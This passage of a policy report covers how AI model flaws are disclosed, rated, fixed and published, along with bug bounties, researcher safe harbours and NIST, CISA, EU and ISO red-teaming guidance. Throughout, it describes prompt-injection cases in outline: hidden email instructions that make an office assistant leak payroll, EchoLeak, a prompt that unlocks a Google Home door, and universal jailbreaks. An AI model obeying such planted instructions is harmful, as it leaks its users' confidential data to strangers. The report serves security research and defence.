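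But these measures help victims only after someone has discovered the incident and knows whose model was responsible. The companies that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusions, and even a company that had noticed one might have been unable to tell which AI developer to contact. Anthropic notified its first three victims promptly once it knew about them, but the victims of the January incident had to wait until at least August. Better detection by the organisation running the test would therefore have helped outsiders more than faster notification. The measures are also voluntary, so a victim cannot insist on either.

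NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces an internal report, IR 8621, on a workshop that drew more than 400 participants in May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. At the workshop, NIST proposed to update its advice on responding to cyberattacks to cover attacks on AI, and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety.

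NIST's list of future work also includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. The companies whose systems the models entered did not belong to any of these groups, so Parnes's criticism applies better to this list than to the October practices.

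## Reporting flaws and fixing them

Suppose the red team finds that a hidden instruction in a supplier's email can make the office assistant send the payroll file to a stranger. Someone then has to reproduce the attack, rate its severity, tell whoever can fix it, reduce the risk, check the fix and decide what to publish. Software companies have long handled these steps through *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, an agreed process for reporting a flaw to those who can fix it before anyone makes it public. Each step tends to be harder when the flaw is in a model.

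| Step | Typical software bug | Weakness in an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | The same input usually causes the same failure | The same input may work once in 100 tries |
| Rate severity | Depends on what the attacker needs and what damage follows | Also depends on how often the attack works and what the model has permission to do |
| Tell the owner | Often one company | The model's developer, the product's maker and perhaps rival developers |
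| Mitigate | Change the code | Retrain, filter or remove permissions, often with only partial success |
| Check the fix | Repeat the attack and a few variations | Repeat it many times, reword it, and test again after each model update |
| Publish | Usually once a fix is available | Perhaps before anyone knows a complete fix |

### Reproducing a flaw and rating it

Google began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) explains that even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough to reproduce a problem. Closely related models can respond differently to the same request, and a flaw can disappear and return as a model's training changes. When Google's staff can't reproduce an attack, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack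 works only about once in 100 tries.

Google would need about 300 tries to be fairly sure of seeing such an attack work. A red team can save the company much of this effort by sharing the full conversation and the details that should accompany any attack success rate.

OpenAI (2026) instead uses a threshold in the public Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March, which accepts agent hijacking only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This keeps staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some serious attacks. A hijack that works 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent emails. Staff also need a fair number of tries to apply the threshold reliably, because an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed fewer than five times in ten about 38% of the time.

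For conventional software, the usual severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can exploit it remotely, without an account or any help from the victim, and if it does more damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that an attacker could exploit with a single email, scored 9.3.

This scale suits agent hijacking fairly well, but it measures the difficulty of an attack only coarsely. An attack that works 90% of the time can receive the same score as one that works 2% of the time, so the red team should report the success rate separately, along with the permissions the assistant had. The scale suits jailbreaks less well because, as Brown and Jaycox point out, a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on anyone else hard to assess.

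### Telling everyone who can fix it

At least two companies can do something about the payroll leak. The assistant's maker can stop the assistant from emailing strangers, and the model's developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions. Rival developers may also need to know, since attacks that work on one company's model often work on another's.

Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and reported it to OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination could have avoided this, which is plausible, but they don't say whether Google already knew about the flaw when it released its models. Telling Google would have helped only if it had a workable fix and was willing to use it.

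Disclosure policies differ on who should report a flaw that affects several developers' systems. In a disclosure policy that it replaced in May 2026, Anthropic asked anyone who found a flaw affecting several AI services to send a separate report to each company. This left coordination to the finder, who might be an unpaid volunteer. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, published in August 2026, allows the lab to contact other developers itself if it reasonably believes that a security flaw might transfer to their systems. The lab may also tell the companies that host the affected models.

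If developers accepted a shared form for flaw reports, a finder could write one report and send it to all of them. The form would have to record which models the finder tested and how often the attack worked on each, because another developer's engineers can do very little with the bare claim that "it also affects other models". Separate reporting centres for AI flaws could distribute these reports, but so could existing cybersecurity institutions, which already coordinate disclosures among many parties.

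Flaws in downloadable models are harder to deal with. The developer can publish an improved version, but it can't alter the copies people already have and may not know which companies have built products on them. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect some disclosures to need more time and more participants. For the office assistant, a sensible first step would be to warn companies that have given the affected model access to private files, since they can remove that access without waiting for the improved version.

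### Living with flaws that have no complete fix

Adversarial examples are images altered to make a computer misclassify them. Researchers have studied them for over a decade but have made little progress on preventing them. Sinha and colleagues compare such weaknesses with two long-standing problems in conventional computing.

Experts consider Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, unpatchable in general. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. Spectre attacks use the traces this leaves to read data that should be off limits. Flaws in the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach, are also hard to eliminate. The basic protocol doesn't verify these announcements, so one network can divert another's traffic, but the protocol is too entrenched to replace.

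The industry blocks specific known attacks on both where it can, makes other attacks harder, and adds further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. The comparison shows that a company can responsibly use technology with a permanent weakness if it doesn't rely on that technology alone for security. But blocking known attacks probably achieves less for language models, because anyone who can write can try rewording a prompt injection, while Spectre attacks take considerable technical skill.

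Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI has one advantage because companies are not yet locked into insecure designs the way the internet is locked into its routing protocol. That advantage shrinks as more offices come to depend on assistants that read strangers' emails alongside confidential files.

Sinha and colleagues also propose borrowing a record-keeping system from software security. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of weakness, such as SQL injection. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers each known flaw in a particular product. They would treat an unpatchable AI weakness as a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry.

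Under this scheme, indirect prompt injection would be a class and EchoLeak one instance of it. Microsoft could mark EchoLeak as fixed without implying that Copilot was immune to hostile emails. A buyer could look up how many instances had affected a product and how quickly its maker had dealt with them.

The difficulty is deciding when two attacks are the same instance. Brown and Jaycox say that Google struggles to identify duplicate jailbreaks, and that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks. If every new wording received its own number, the list would soon be useless. It might be better to number each failed control, such as a link filter that lets one type of address through, and record the different wordings as examples. This works less well for a jailbreak that defeats only the model's training, because it may be unclear exactly what failed.

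### Checking that the fix works

If an attack was unreliable before a fix, one failed attempt afterward is little evidence that the fix worked. Even 50 failures in a row would be weak evidence if a hostile email had worked only 2% of the time before, so the red team should use the original success rate to decide how many times to repeat the attack.

Retesting with only the original wording also can't show whether the fix covers anything else. Transluce's policy allows it to withhold some attack texts from developers so that it can later check whether they have fixed the broader problem. The assistant's maker could ask its red team to do the same, though its engineers would then have fewer examples to learn from.

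A fix can also fail later, or may never have been complete. A Greek news report, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), retells an IEEE Spectrum article by a researcher who, with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, described seven jailbreaks in July. Two worked on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved". The researcher says he later tried one of them again with the same prompts and it still worked. He also says Anthropic didn't answer his reports. This is only his account, and a later model update might have reintroduced the flaw. Either way, a "resolved" label is of little use unless it includes the model version and someone retests each new version.

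### Publishing or withholding the details

Someone who finds an ordinary bug can usually wait for a patch before publishing. If no complete fix exists, waiting for one could mean never publishing.

The argument for withholding details is that attackers can use them immediately, while defenders may be unable to respond. This argument is strongest for downloadable models, because an attack that works on a released copy will keep working on it. Under its policy, Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, particularly for open-weight models and other systems that nobody could feasibly patch.

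The argument for publishing flaws is that customers cannot protect themselves against flaws they don't know about. A hospital that knows its assistant obeys hidden instructions can disconnect it from patient records immediately, even if the developer never fixes the flaw. Publishing also gives developers a reason to spend money on the problem and alerts their competitors to it. Attackers may already have found the flaw, in which case secrecy mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

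These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because customers mainly need to know which products are vulnerable, what an attacker can achieve and which permissions to remove. They rarely need the working attack. Someone who finds a flaw can publish what customers need and give the exact wording of the attack only to developers and trusted testers. However, other researchers then can't check the claim, and a skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct the wording from the published description.

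A deadline helps stop a developer from delaying indefinitely. Transluce generally publishes security flaws in public systems within 60 days of notifying the developer, unless both agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. Sixty days is short for a complicated product, since Microsoft needed about five months to fix EchoLeak.

Transluce's definition of a security flaw also requires that a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Read strictly, this excludes unfixable weaknesses, for which the timing of publication is most contentious. However, Transluce states in its policy that the definition includes the most severe safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. It decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of most other problems with a model's behaviour, based partly on whether secrecy would help or harm public safety.

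Developers' own terms also differ. Google requires time to fix a flaw before it will pay for the report, but Brown and Jaycox write that "we buy bugs, not silence" and that Google doesn't try to control what researchers disclose. In the public bounty terms it adopted in May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to reveal nothing until it confirms in writing that they can. The terms set no deadline for that confirmation.

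### Legal protection for outside testers

A hired red team's contract authorises its attacks, but an independent researcher who tests the office assistant may not have permission. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime, but in 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under that law for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, says the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For example, someone who gets a chatbot to give discriminatory advice may not have tested its security. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from suing.

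Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or by suspending the accounts of researchers who report flaws. The brief summarises a study of seven leading developers by Longpre and colleagues (2024), *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which proposes two voluntary commitments. A *legal safe harbour* would commit a company not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows established disclosure practices, and a *technical safe harbour* would commit it not to close researchers' accounts for such research.

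Longpre and colleagues consider it especially important that, under the legal safe harbour, the company is not the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Otherwise, it could withdraw the protection from someone whose findings embarrassed it. There is good reason to let the company suspend an account temporarily, since a criminal can also claim to be a researcher and monitoring staff have to act quickly when an account starts requesting attack code. An independent reviewer could still decide whether the suspension should stand.

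Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's version of the paper says OpenAI, Google and Meta offer bug bounties and legal protection for security research, but that existing safe harbours don't cover research into safety and trustworthiness. It criticises Meta and Anthropic for reserving the right to decide who is acting in good faith. Anthropic's May 2026 terms still reserve that right. In them, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules "in our sole determination", but does not promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

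HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January as a standard solution. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against researchers for authorised work and to support them if a third party does. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May terms has a blank entry for this safe harbour, although an earlier Anthropic programme carried HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects many of its outside testers through an application process, which doesn't help people outside that process who find a flaw by chance.

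Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten US state bills on advanced AI it examined. The bills regulate developers but could still affect researchers. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and a cautious developer might respond by refusing to help researchers as well as criminals. Transluce gives developers an incentive to protect researchers even without legislation, since it may withhold advance notice from those that offer no safe harbour or have repeatedly retaliated against researchers.

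### What AI bug bounties pay for

When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Companies have since begun to pay for reports of some of these issues. They usually accept reports of a hijacked agent harming its user, but exclude jailbreaks or send them to a separate programme.

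| Programme | What it pays for | Main exclusion | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Model safety issues, under the 2023 terms | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Agent hijacking, other harmful actions by agents, and leaks of OpenAI's secrets | Jailbreaks | $7,500 |
| Google AI bounty | Security flaws and harmful actions involving AI products | Content problems such as hallucinations | $30,000 |
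| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Conventional software flaws | $35,000 |

Before bonuses, OpenAI pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional software flaw, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is more than 13 times the maximum that the journalist Tom Quinn reports for a safety flaw. A hijacked agent could leak the same confidential files as a software bug, so the gap seems hard to justify by harm alone. In practice the difference may be smaller, because OpenAI can move a report from one programme to the other.

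OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of flaws that qualify under Google's rules: a hidden prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. In both, an outsider harms a user who did nothing wrong. In the AI bounty program's first year, Google received over 140 reports about generative AI and paid more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make changes, similar to the rate for Google's other bounties. By October 2025, Google had paid over $430,000 for flaws in AI products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

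Anthropic's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company accepts reports of them by email and pays for some through a programme that researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives participants free access to a model for testing and a set of harmful biological questions that a successful jailbreak must get it to answer. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even resolved jailbreaks unless Anthropic consents to publication. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, since publishing them would spoil the test. Permanent secrecy about a fixed jailbreak is harder to defend, because the jailbreak might still work on other companies' models.

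Higher payments also attract bad reports, which AI has made very easy to write. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that the code-sharing site split its bounty into public and private schemes. Real flaws can also overwhelm the people who fix them. In October, Anthropic (2026) said that partners in its Project Glasswing had found many software vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. Anthropic's bounty now requires a working demonstration, and OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports. These rules filter out invented bugs, but they disadvantage a researcher whose attack works once in 100 tries, because the company's staff may try it ten times and close the report.

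## What NIST and other standards bodies say about AI red teaming

NIST has published guidance on many of the tasks that surround an AI red-team test, but it doesn't appear to have published a document devoted to carrying one out. Companies that pay for reports of AI flaws each set their own rules for what counts as a successful attack and when a researcher may publish. Hired red teams negotiate similar questions with every new client. A standards body could settle some of these questions for everyone.

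### How NIST writes guidance

NIST normally publishes a draft, invites comments, revises the text and then issues a final version. This can involve many steps, as it has for the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST released a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop in April and ran three working sessions in August and September. In December it published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), and allowed about six weeks for comments. It held a second workshop in January 2026. The slides from that workshop, *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (NIST, 2026), list an initial public draft, a third workshop and possibly a second public draft as steps remaining before the final version.

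Anyone can send NIST comments. When NIST asked for advice on AI guidance in 2024, for example, the AI policy think tank IAPS (2024) sent a recommendation that covered evaluation, auditing and red teaming together. Comments on the Cyber AI Profile are subject to release under freedom of information law, so outsiders can find out which companies wanted which changes. NIST also asks about patents that anyone following the guidance would have to use, and may require their owners to license them on reasonable terms. This would matter if a security vendor proposed its own patented attack method for a red-teaming guide.

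NIST guidance can take years to develop. In December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a second draft of its cybersecurity profile for chip manufacturers, 22 months after the first. AI developers released several generations of models in that time. In response to comments, NIST had removed some tables and made it clearer that the document is voluntary.

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

NIST is not a regulator, and *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes the Cyber AI Profile as voluntary for most organisations. But NIST also writes mandatory standards for federal agencies. One of these, FIPS 200, requires agencies to select security controls from the NIST catalogue SP 800-53 for all but their national security systems. A control is a safeguard or a regular activity, such as limiting who can read a file or testing a system for weaknesses.

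A private hospital has no such duty, but if it writes a NIST document into its contract with the office assistant's maker, an auditor can check whether the maker follows it.

Under an AI law that Texas enacted in 2025, a company can defend itself against an enforcement action by showing that it discovered the violation through red-team testing. Discovery through an internal review also qualifies if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. The law doesn't require red teaming, but it gives companies a reason to do it and to keep records of it.

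Courts and regulators may judge companies against a voluntary document even without such a law. Crowell's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) predicts that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs judging whether a company took enough care. Crowell is a law firm that benefits when clients worry about compliance, and its prediction concerns a preliminary draft. But a judge deciding whether a company tested its assistant adequately will need a standard, and a NIST document would be an obvious choice.

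How much difference this makes depends on how precise the text is. If the hospital's contract only requires the maker to "perform red teaming", the maker could spend an afternoon typing trick questions into the assistant and truthfully claim to have complied. A contract that required a written threat model, independent testers and a minimum number of days of testing would be much harder to satisfy with so little effort.

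### Guidance on conventional security tests

NIST's main guide to conventional security testing, SP 800-115, dates from 2008. It divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers who gain access during the attack phase return to discovery, because they can see parts of the system that were hidden before. The guide distinguishes overt tests, which the organisation's security staff know about, from covert ones, which senior managers approve without telling those staff. It also includes a template for rules of engagement that covers the scope, the schedule, the people involved and what to do if the test causes an incident.

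A red team hired to attack the office assistant could use much of this unchanged. It would still have to agree on a scope, get permission, protect any data it obtained and write a report. But the guide predates language models, so it doesn't cover a hostile email that fails 49 times and then works, or a model update that suddenly changes the results. Its four phases are also less useful for AI than OWASP's eight, which include a separate check on whether an attacker can keep control through the assistant's memory.

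SP 800-53 is a catalogue of briefly described controls from which organisations choose. Control CA-8 requires penetration tests but lets the organisation decide which systems to test and how often. One optional addition calls for independent testers. Another, CA-8(2), calls for red-team exercises, run under agreed rules, that simulate an adversary's attempts to break in. The organisation also decides what these exercises will be.

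NIST groups systems by how much harm a security failure would cause, and recommends a baseline set of controls for each group. CA-8 is in the baseline for high-impact systems only, and the red-team exercises are in none of the baselines. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, includes red-team exercises in its Revision 5 baselines for both moderate- and high-impact services. Cloud providers may therefore have to run exercises that NIST treats as optional in order to sell to the government.

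AI products can already become subject to binding requirements this way, since a company that sells the office assistant to an agency as a cloud service may need FedRAMP approval. However, CA-8 does not require the exercise to include the model. A red team could break into the company's servers and report what it found without sending the assistant any hostile emails.

### The 2023 mandate and its revocation

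President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to establish guidelines, including "appropriate procedures and processes" (as quoted by IAPS), to enable AI developers to conduct red-teaming tests. The instruction applied especially to dual-use foundation models, meaning powerful general-purpose models that could also help someone cause serious harm. It excluded AI used in national security systems.

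The order also required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government how those models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Developers would still have been free to run other tests, but NIST would have influenced what they had to report.

NIST met the deadline in July 2024 with several documents, including a final profile on generative AI and a first draft of guidance on misuse. Both treat red teaming as one part of managing risk. Neither gives testers a full procedure, so it is debatable whether NIST delivered what the order described.

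President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended both the instruction and the reporting requirement. NIST did not have to withdraw what it had already published, and it continues to build on some of it. It also doesn't need a new order to write a red-teaming guide. The January 2026 workshop slides list the tasks that Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave CAISI in June 2025, including developing best practices and standards for improving AI security. That task is broad enough to include red teaming, but it doesn't mention red teaming or set a deadline.

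### The risk management framework and its generative AI profile

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, covers every kind of AI risk, from security to discrimination. It divides risk management into four functions: *govern*, *map*, *measure* and *manage*. Under *measure*, for example, an organisation should evaluate and document how secure and resilient its AI system is. The framework does not prescribe a method, but its online playbook suggests red-team exercises as one option.

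The generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, is more specific, listing 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens and more than 200 suggested actions. One action is to red-team a system to test both how well it resists attacks such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction, and whether it could be used to attack other systems, for example by writing malicious code. People use the term "AI red teaming" for both of these security questions.

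According to the profile, members of the public who take part in red teaming can show how ordinary users might run into harm, while specialists in a field such as cybersecurity can find problems that take expertise to recognise. Some exercises combine the two groups, and others pair people with AI systems that generate attacks. NIST adds that the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise, and that organisations should analyse the results further before basing decisions on them.

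A red team that followed the profile would know which kinds of attack to try on the office assistant. It would still have to decide how many hostile emails to send, how to search for better ones, what counts as a success and which results should delay the launch. These choices can greatly change the measured success rate.

NIST is replacing the framework, and on 9 December 2026 it released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment (NIST, 2026). The announcement's graphic shows the same four functions as version 1.0, so organisations that built their procedures around that version may not have to reorganise them. Until NIST finishes the new framework, version 1.0 and its generative AI profile remain the final texts.

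### AI 800-1 and the misuse of models

The generative AI profile would be the most help to the office assistant's maker, but the developer of the underlying model also has to consider customers who want to use the model for attacks. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, covers managing that risk, from anticipating what attackers might want before a model exists to responding to misuse after its release. It has one appendix on cyber misuse and another on chemical and biological misuse.

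In the draft of NIST AI 800-1, red teaming is one way to measure misuse risk, mainly by testing whether someone could get around a model's safeguards. It is therefore the NIST document closest to the safeguard tests that Scale AI and others carry out. It is much less useful to a team testing whether a stranger's email can hijack an agent, because the user in that case is not misusing the model.

AI 800-1 has also remained a draft for more than two years. NIST released the first version in July 2024 and revised it after feedback from more than 70 experts in industry and academia. The second version came out in January 2025, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page set a public comment deadline of 15 March 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page still listed it as a draft in October 2026, 19 months after comments closed.

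NIST has another source of authority for this work besides the revoked order. Notes in the second draft cite a national security memorandum that directed the AI Safety Institute to issue guidance on how developers should test, evaluate and manage such risks. NIST also plans to use the draft in other documents, so the draft may influence practice even if it is never finalized.

### The Cyber AI Profile

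NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) is mainly for chief information security officers and others who have to fit AI into an existing security programme. It covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. An attack on an office's AI assistant belongs to the first area, and a criminal's use of a model to break into a hospital belongs to the third.

The January slides list complaints that NIST had heard from security professionals, who said they already had a full workload and wanted help setting priorities. They also reported that AI and cybersecurity specialists use different terms and have little training in common, and they urged NIST to build on existing frameworks instead of creating new ones.

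Megas and colleagues organised the profile around the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of what a security programme should achieve. One outcome is that an organisation identifies improvements from security tests and exercises, including those it runs with suppliers. The profile adds priorities and AI-specific considerations to these outcomes. A security officer can use it to argue for a red-team budget, but would need other documents to design the test.

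Megas and colleagues also describe the profile's recommendations as technology-neutral. Neutral advice goes out of date more slowly, which is useful when models change every few months. But a guide to agent hijacking can't be neutral, because testing for it depends on how agents read documents and use tools.

### Control overlays for AI systems

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 itself. An *overlay* is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adjusted for a particular kind of system. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline for a series of overlays on AI, numbered IR 8605, which would cover the following:

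| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
| IR 8605A | Using predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using single agents and groups of agents |

The outline focuses on predictive AI, with examples such as a model that forecasts when machinery will need repair and one that screens job applicants. Its list of proposed controls includes CA-8 and a related control, SA-11(5), under which developers penetration-test what they build. The outline gives only the names of these controls and doesn't explain how to test a model. The list omits the red-team exercises in CA-8(2), although NIST says the list is incomplete.

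Including CA-8 in the overlay would still lead organisations that follow it to add penetration tests they might otherwise skip. NIST assumes that these organisations have already adopted the baseline for moderate-impact systems, which does not contain CA-8.

The proposed format could also help red teams, because each control would list the codes of the relevant attacks in NIST's taxonomy. A team that hijacked the office assistant through an email could look up the code for indirect prompt injection, find the controls that address it and suggest them in its report. Engineers would then receive a finding in the terms their auditors already use.

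The work is behind schedule. NIST had planned to release a first public draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, but the January outline moved this to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. On 20 October, the project page still had only a concept paper and the outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The volume on agents is planned last, even though agents raise some of the most urgent security questions.

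These overlays would also be optional for most users. NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find relevant. For developers, NIST plans to link the SP 800-53 controls to AI 800-1 and to SP 800-218A, its guide to developing generative AI securely, if resources allow. That could reduce duplicated work for companies that have to satisfy several documents.

### Whether NIST has a red-teaming guide

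None of these documents is a guide to red-teaming an AI system. The January 2026 slides also list NIST's security work on AI, and that list doesn't include a red-teaming guide. It does include Dioptra, a software platform for testing AI systems, and TrojAI, a series of challenges in detecting poisoned models. A red team might use either, but neither is a guide to planning a test or interpreting the results.

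NIST's more recent publications leave the same gap. AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 cover benchmarks, and the November draft covers uplift studies. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA help keep a test contained. The attack taxonomy is groundwork for what NIST calls "future practice guides" on assessing and managing security.

CAISI has staff who know how to attack AI systems, so the gap isn't due to a lack of experience. By January 2026, CAISI had completed 14 tests of unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI under voluntary agreements. It had also reported security flaws to three leading US AI companies, after building complete attacks to test how hard the flaws were to exploit. The companies fixed all of them, and OpenAI credited CAISI with finding a series of flaws that could have compromised ChatGPT's agent mode. CAISI published some of what its staff learned about method in its 2025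 study of agent hijacking.

### CISA's argument for software testing practice

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has argued that AI red teaming needs less new guidance than people think. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post from late 2024, Spring and Bawa treat AI red teaming as part of the established software practice of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its purpose. Spring and Bawa warn AI specialists against reinventing methods that the software industry has developed over more than four decades.

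They answer three arguments for treating AI differently from other software. The first is that AI can endanger people, but ordinary software can too, and they cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The second is that AI has to cope with unfamiliar situations, but so does the software in a car's brakes, which must respond correctly to a slippery road or an unexpected pedestrian.

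The third reason is that AI behaves unpredictably, so testers may need many attempts to find a failure. Spring and Bawa reply that the Therac-25 flaw was a *race condition*, an error that occurs only when operations happen in a particular order and can be very hard to reproduce. They also point to a 2021 flaw in the NGINX web server, where changing about one byte of the server's input could give an attacker full control of the machine.

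These comparisons are good evidence that intermittent failures are not new, but they are less convincing about what happens after testers find one. Engineers can usually remove a race condition once they understand it, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a language model reliably ignore instructions in a stranger's email. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. But engineers can still prove useful facts about particular programs, though rarely about large language models.

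The office assistant shows where CISA's approach works well and where it needs additions. Its maker can specify that the assistant must ask for approval before sending any email, and ordinary software tests can check that it always does. But the maker can't list every hostile instruction the model should ignore, so testing whether the model ignores them requires adversarial methods and a way to decide how much failure is acceptable.

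Spring and Bawa accept that AI requires some adaptation and new tools, so they disagree with people who want separate AI guidance partly about where that guidance should go. A company would be better off with one testing process that includes an additional section on models, since two separate processes cost more and may both miss attacks that combine a model with ordinary software. In line with this view, CISA includes AI systems in the red-team assessments it offers, and had begun to receive requests for penetration tests of language models.

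However, Spring and Bawa define AI red teaming as third-party evaluation, which would exclude most of the work of in-house teams such as Microsoft's. This could cause confusion, because a contract that required "AI red teaming" might require an outside tester under CISA's definition but not under the broader one that most companies use.

### The European Union's code of practice

European law goes further than this US guidance. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

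The code's safety and security chapter names cyber offence as one of the risks that developers must assess. Red teaming is one of several methods they can use, along with benchmarks, uplift studies and simulations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

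For a red team, *internal validity* would mean that an attack succeeded for the reason the team gives, and not because of a faulty judge. *External validity* would mean that the result also applies outside the test, for example on a real corporate network and not only on a practice range. *Reproducibility* would mean that someone else could repeat the test and get a similar result. Many published attack success rates would fail at least one of these criteria. The criteria describe what good evidence looks like, but they don't explain how to find an attack.

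The code also applies only to developers of the most capable models, so it would not normally cover a company that builds an office assistant on someone else's model. It mainly addresses large-scale harm, and a leak of one hospital's payroll, though serious for the hospital, is hardly a systemic risk.

### International guidance

The planned standard ISO/IEC 42119-7 comes closest to filling the gap, since its subject is red teaming. ISO and IEC's joint AI committee has been developing it as part of a series on testing AI. The series builds on existing software testing standards, as Spring and Bawa recommend. National standards bodies vote on ISO drafts, and users usually have to buy the final text, while NIST's publications are free. An international standard could still be more useful to a company that sells the same assistant in many countries and wants to avoid running a different test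 for each.

The best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute also excludes red-team testing, even the parts that software could automate, such as checking whether a model refuses harmful requests. The document builds on NIST's AI 800-2 and represents more than Singapore's own policy, because its issuer is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

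The network also excludes uplift studies and tests of agents, but it refers readers to other guides for both. It suggests none for red teaming. This is only weak evidence that no suitable guide exists, since the AI safety institute of Japan, a network member, published a full red-teaming method in 2025. The omission does suggest that the members have not yet agreed on a common method.

### What the guidance covers and what is missing

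The table arranges the guidance by the tasks a red team has to carry out.

| Task | Main guidance | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and authorise a test | SP 800-115 | Advice on products that depend on another company's model |
| Require a test | SP 800-53, control CA-8 | A requirement to include the model |
| Choose types of attack | Generative AI profile and NIST's attack taxonomy | A procedure for finding attacks that work on a particular target |
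| Test safeguards against misuse | AI 800-1, second draft | A final version |
| Measure and report results | AI 800-2 (draft) and AI 800-3, for benchmarks | A method for attackers who adapt, and a minimum set of details to report |
| Measure uplift | SP 2400-801, draft | A final version |
| Contain a test | Key practices of October 2026 | Advice on the attacks themselves |
| Link findings to security controls | Planned overlays, IR 8605 | Public drafts, especially for agents |
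| Decide how much testing is enough | Mostly left to each organisation | A minimum budget or a rule for when to stop |

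## Should there be NIST-style best practices for AI red teaming?

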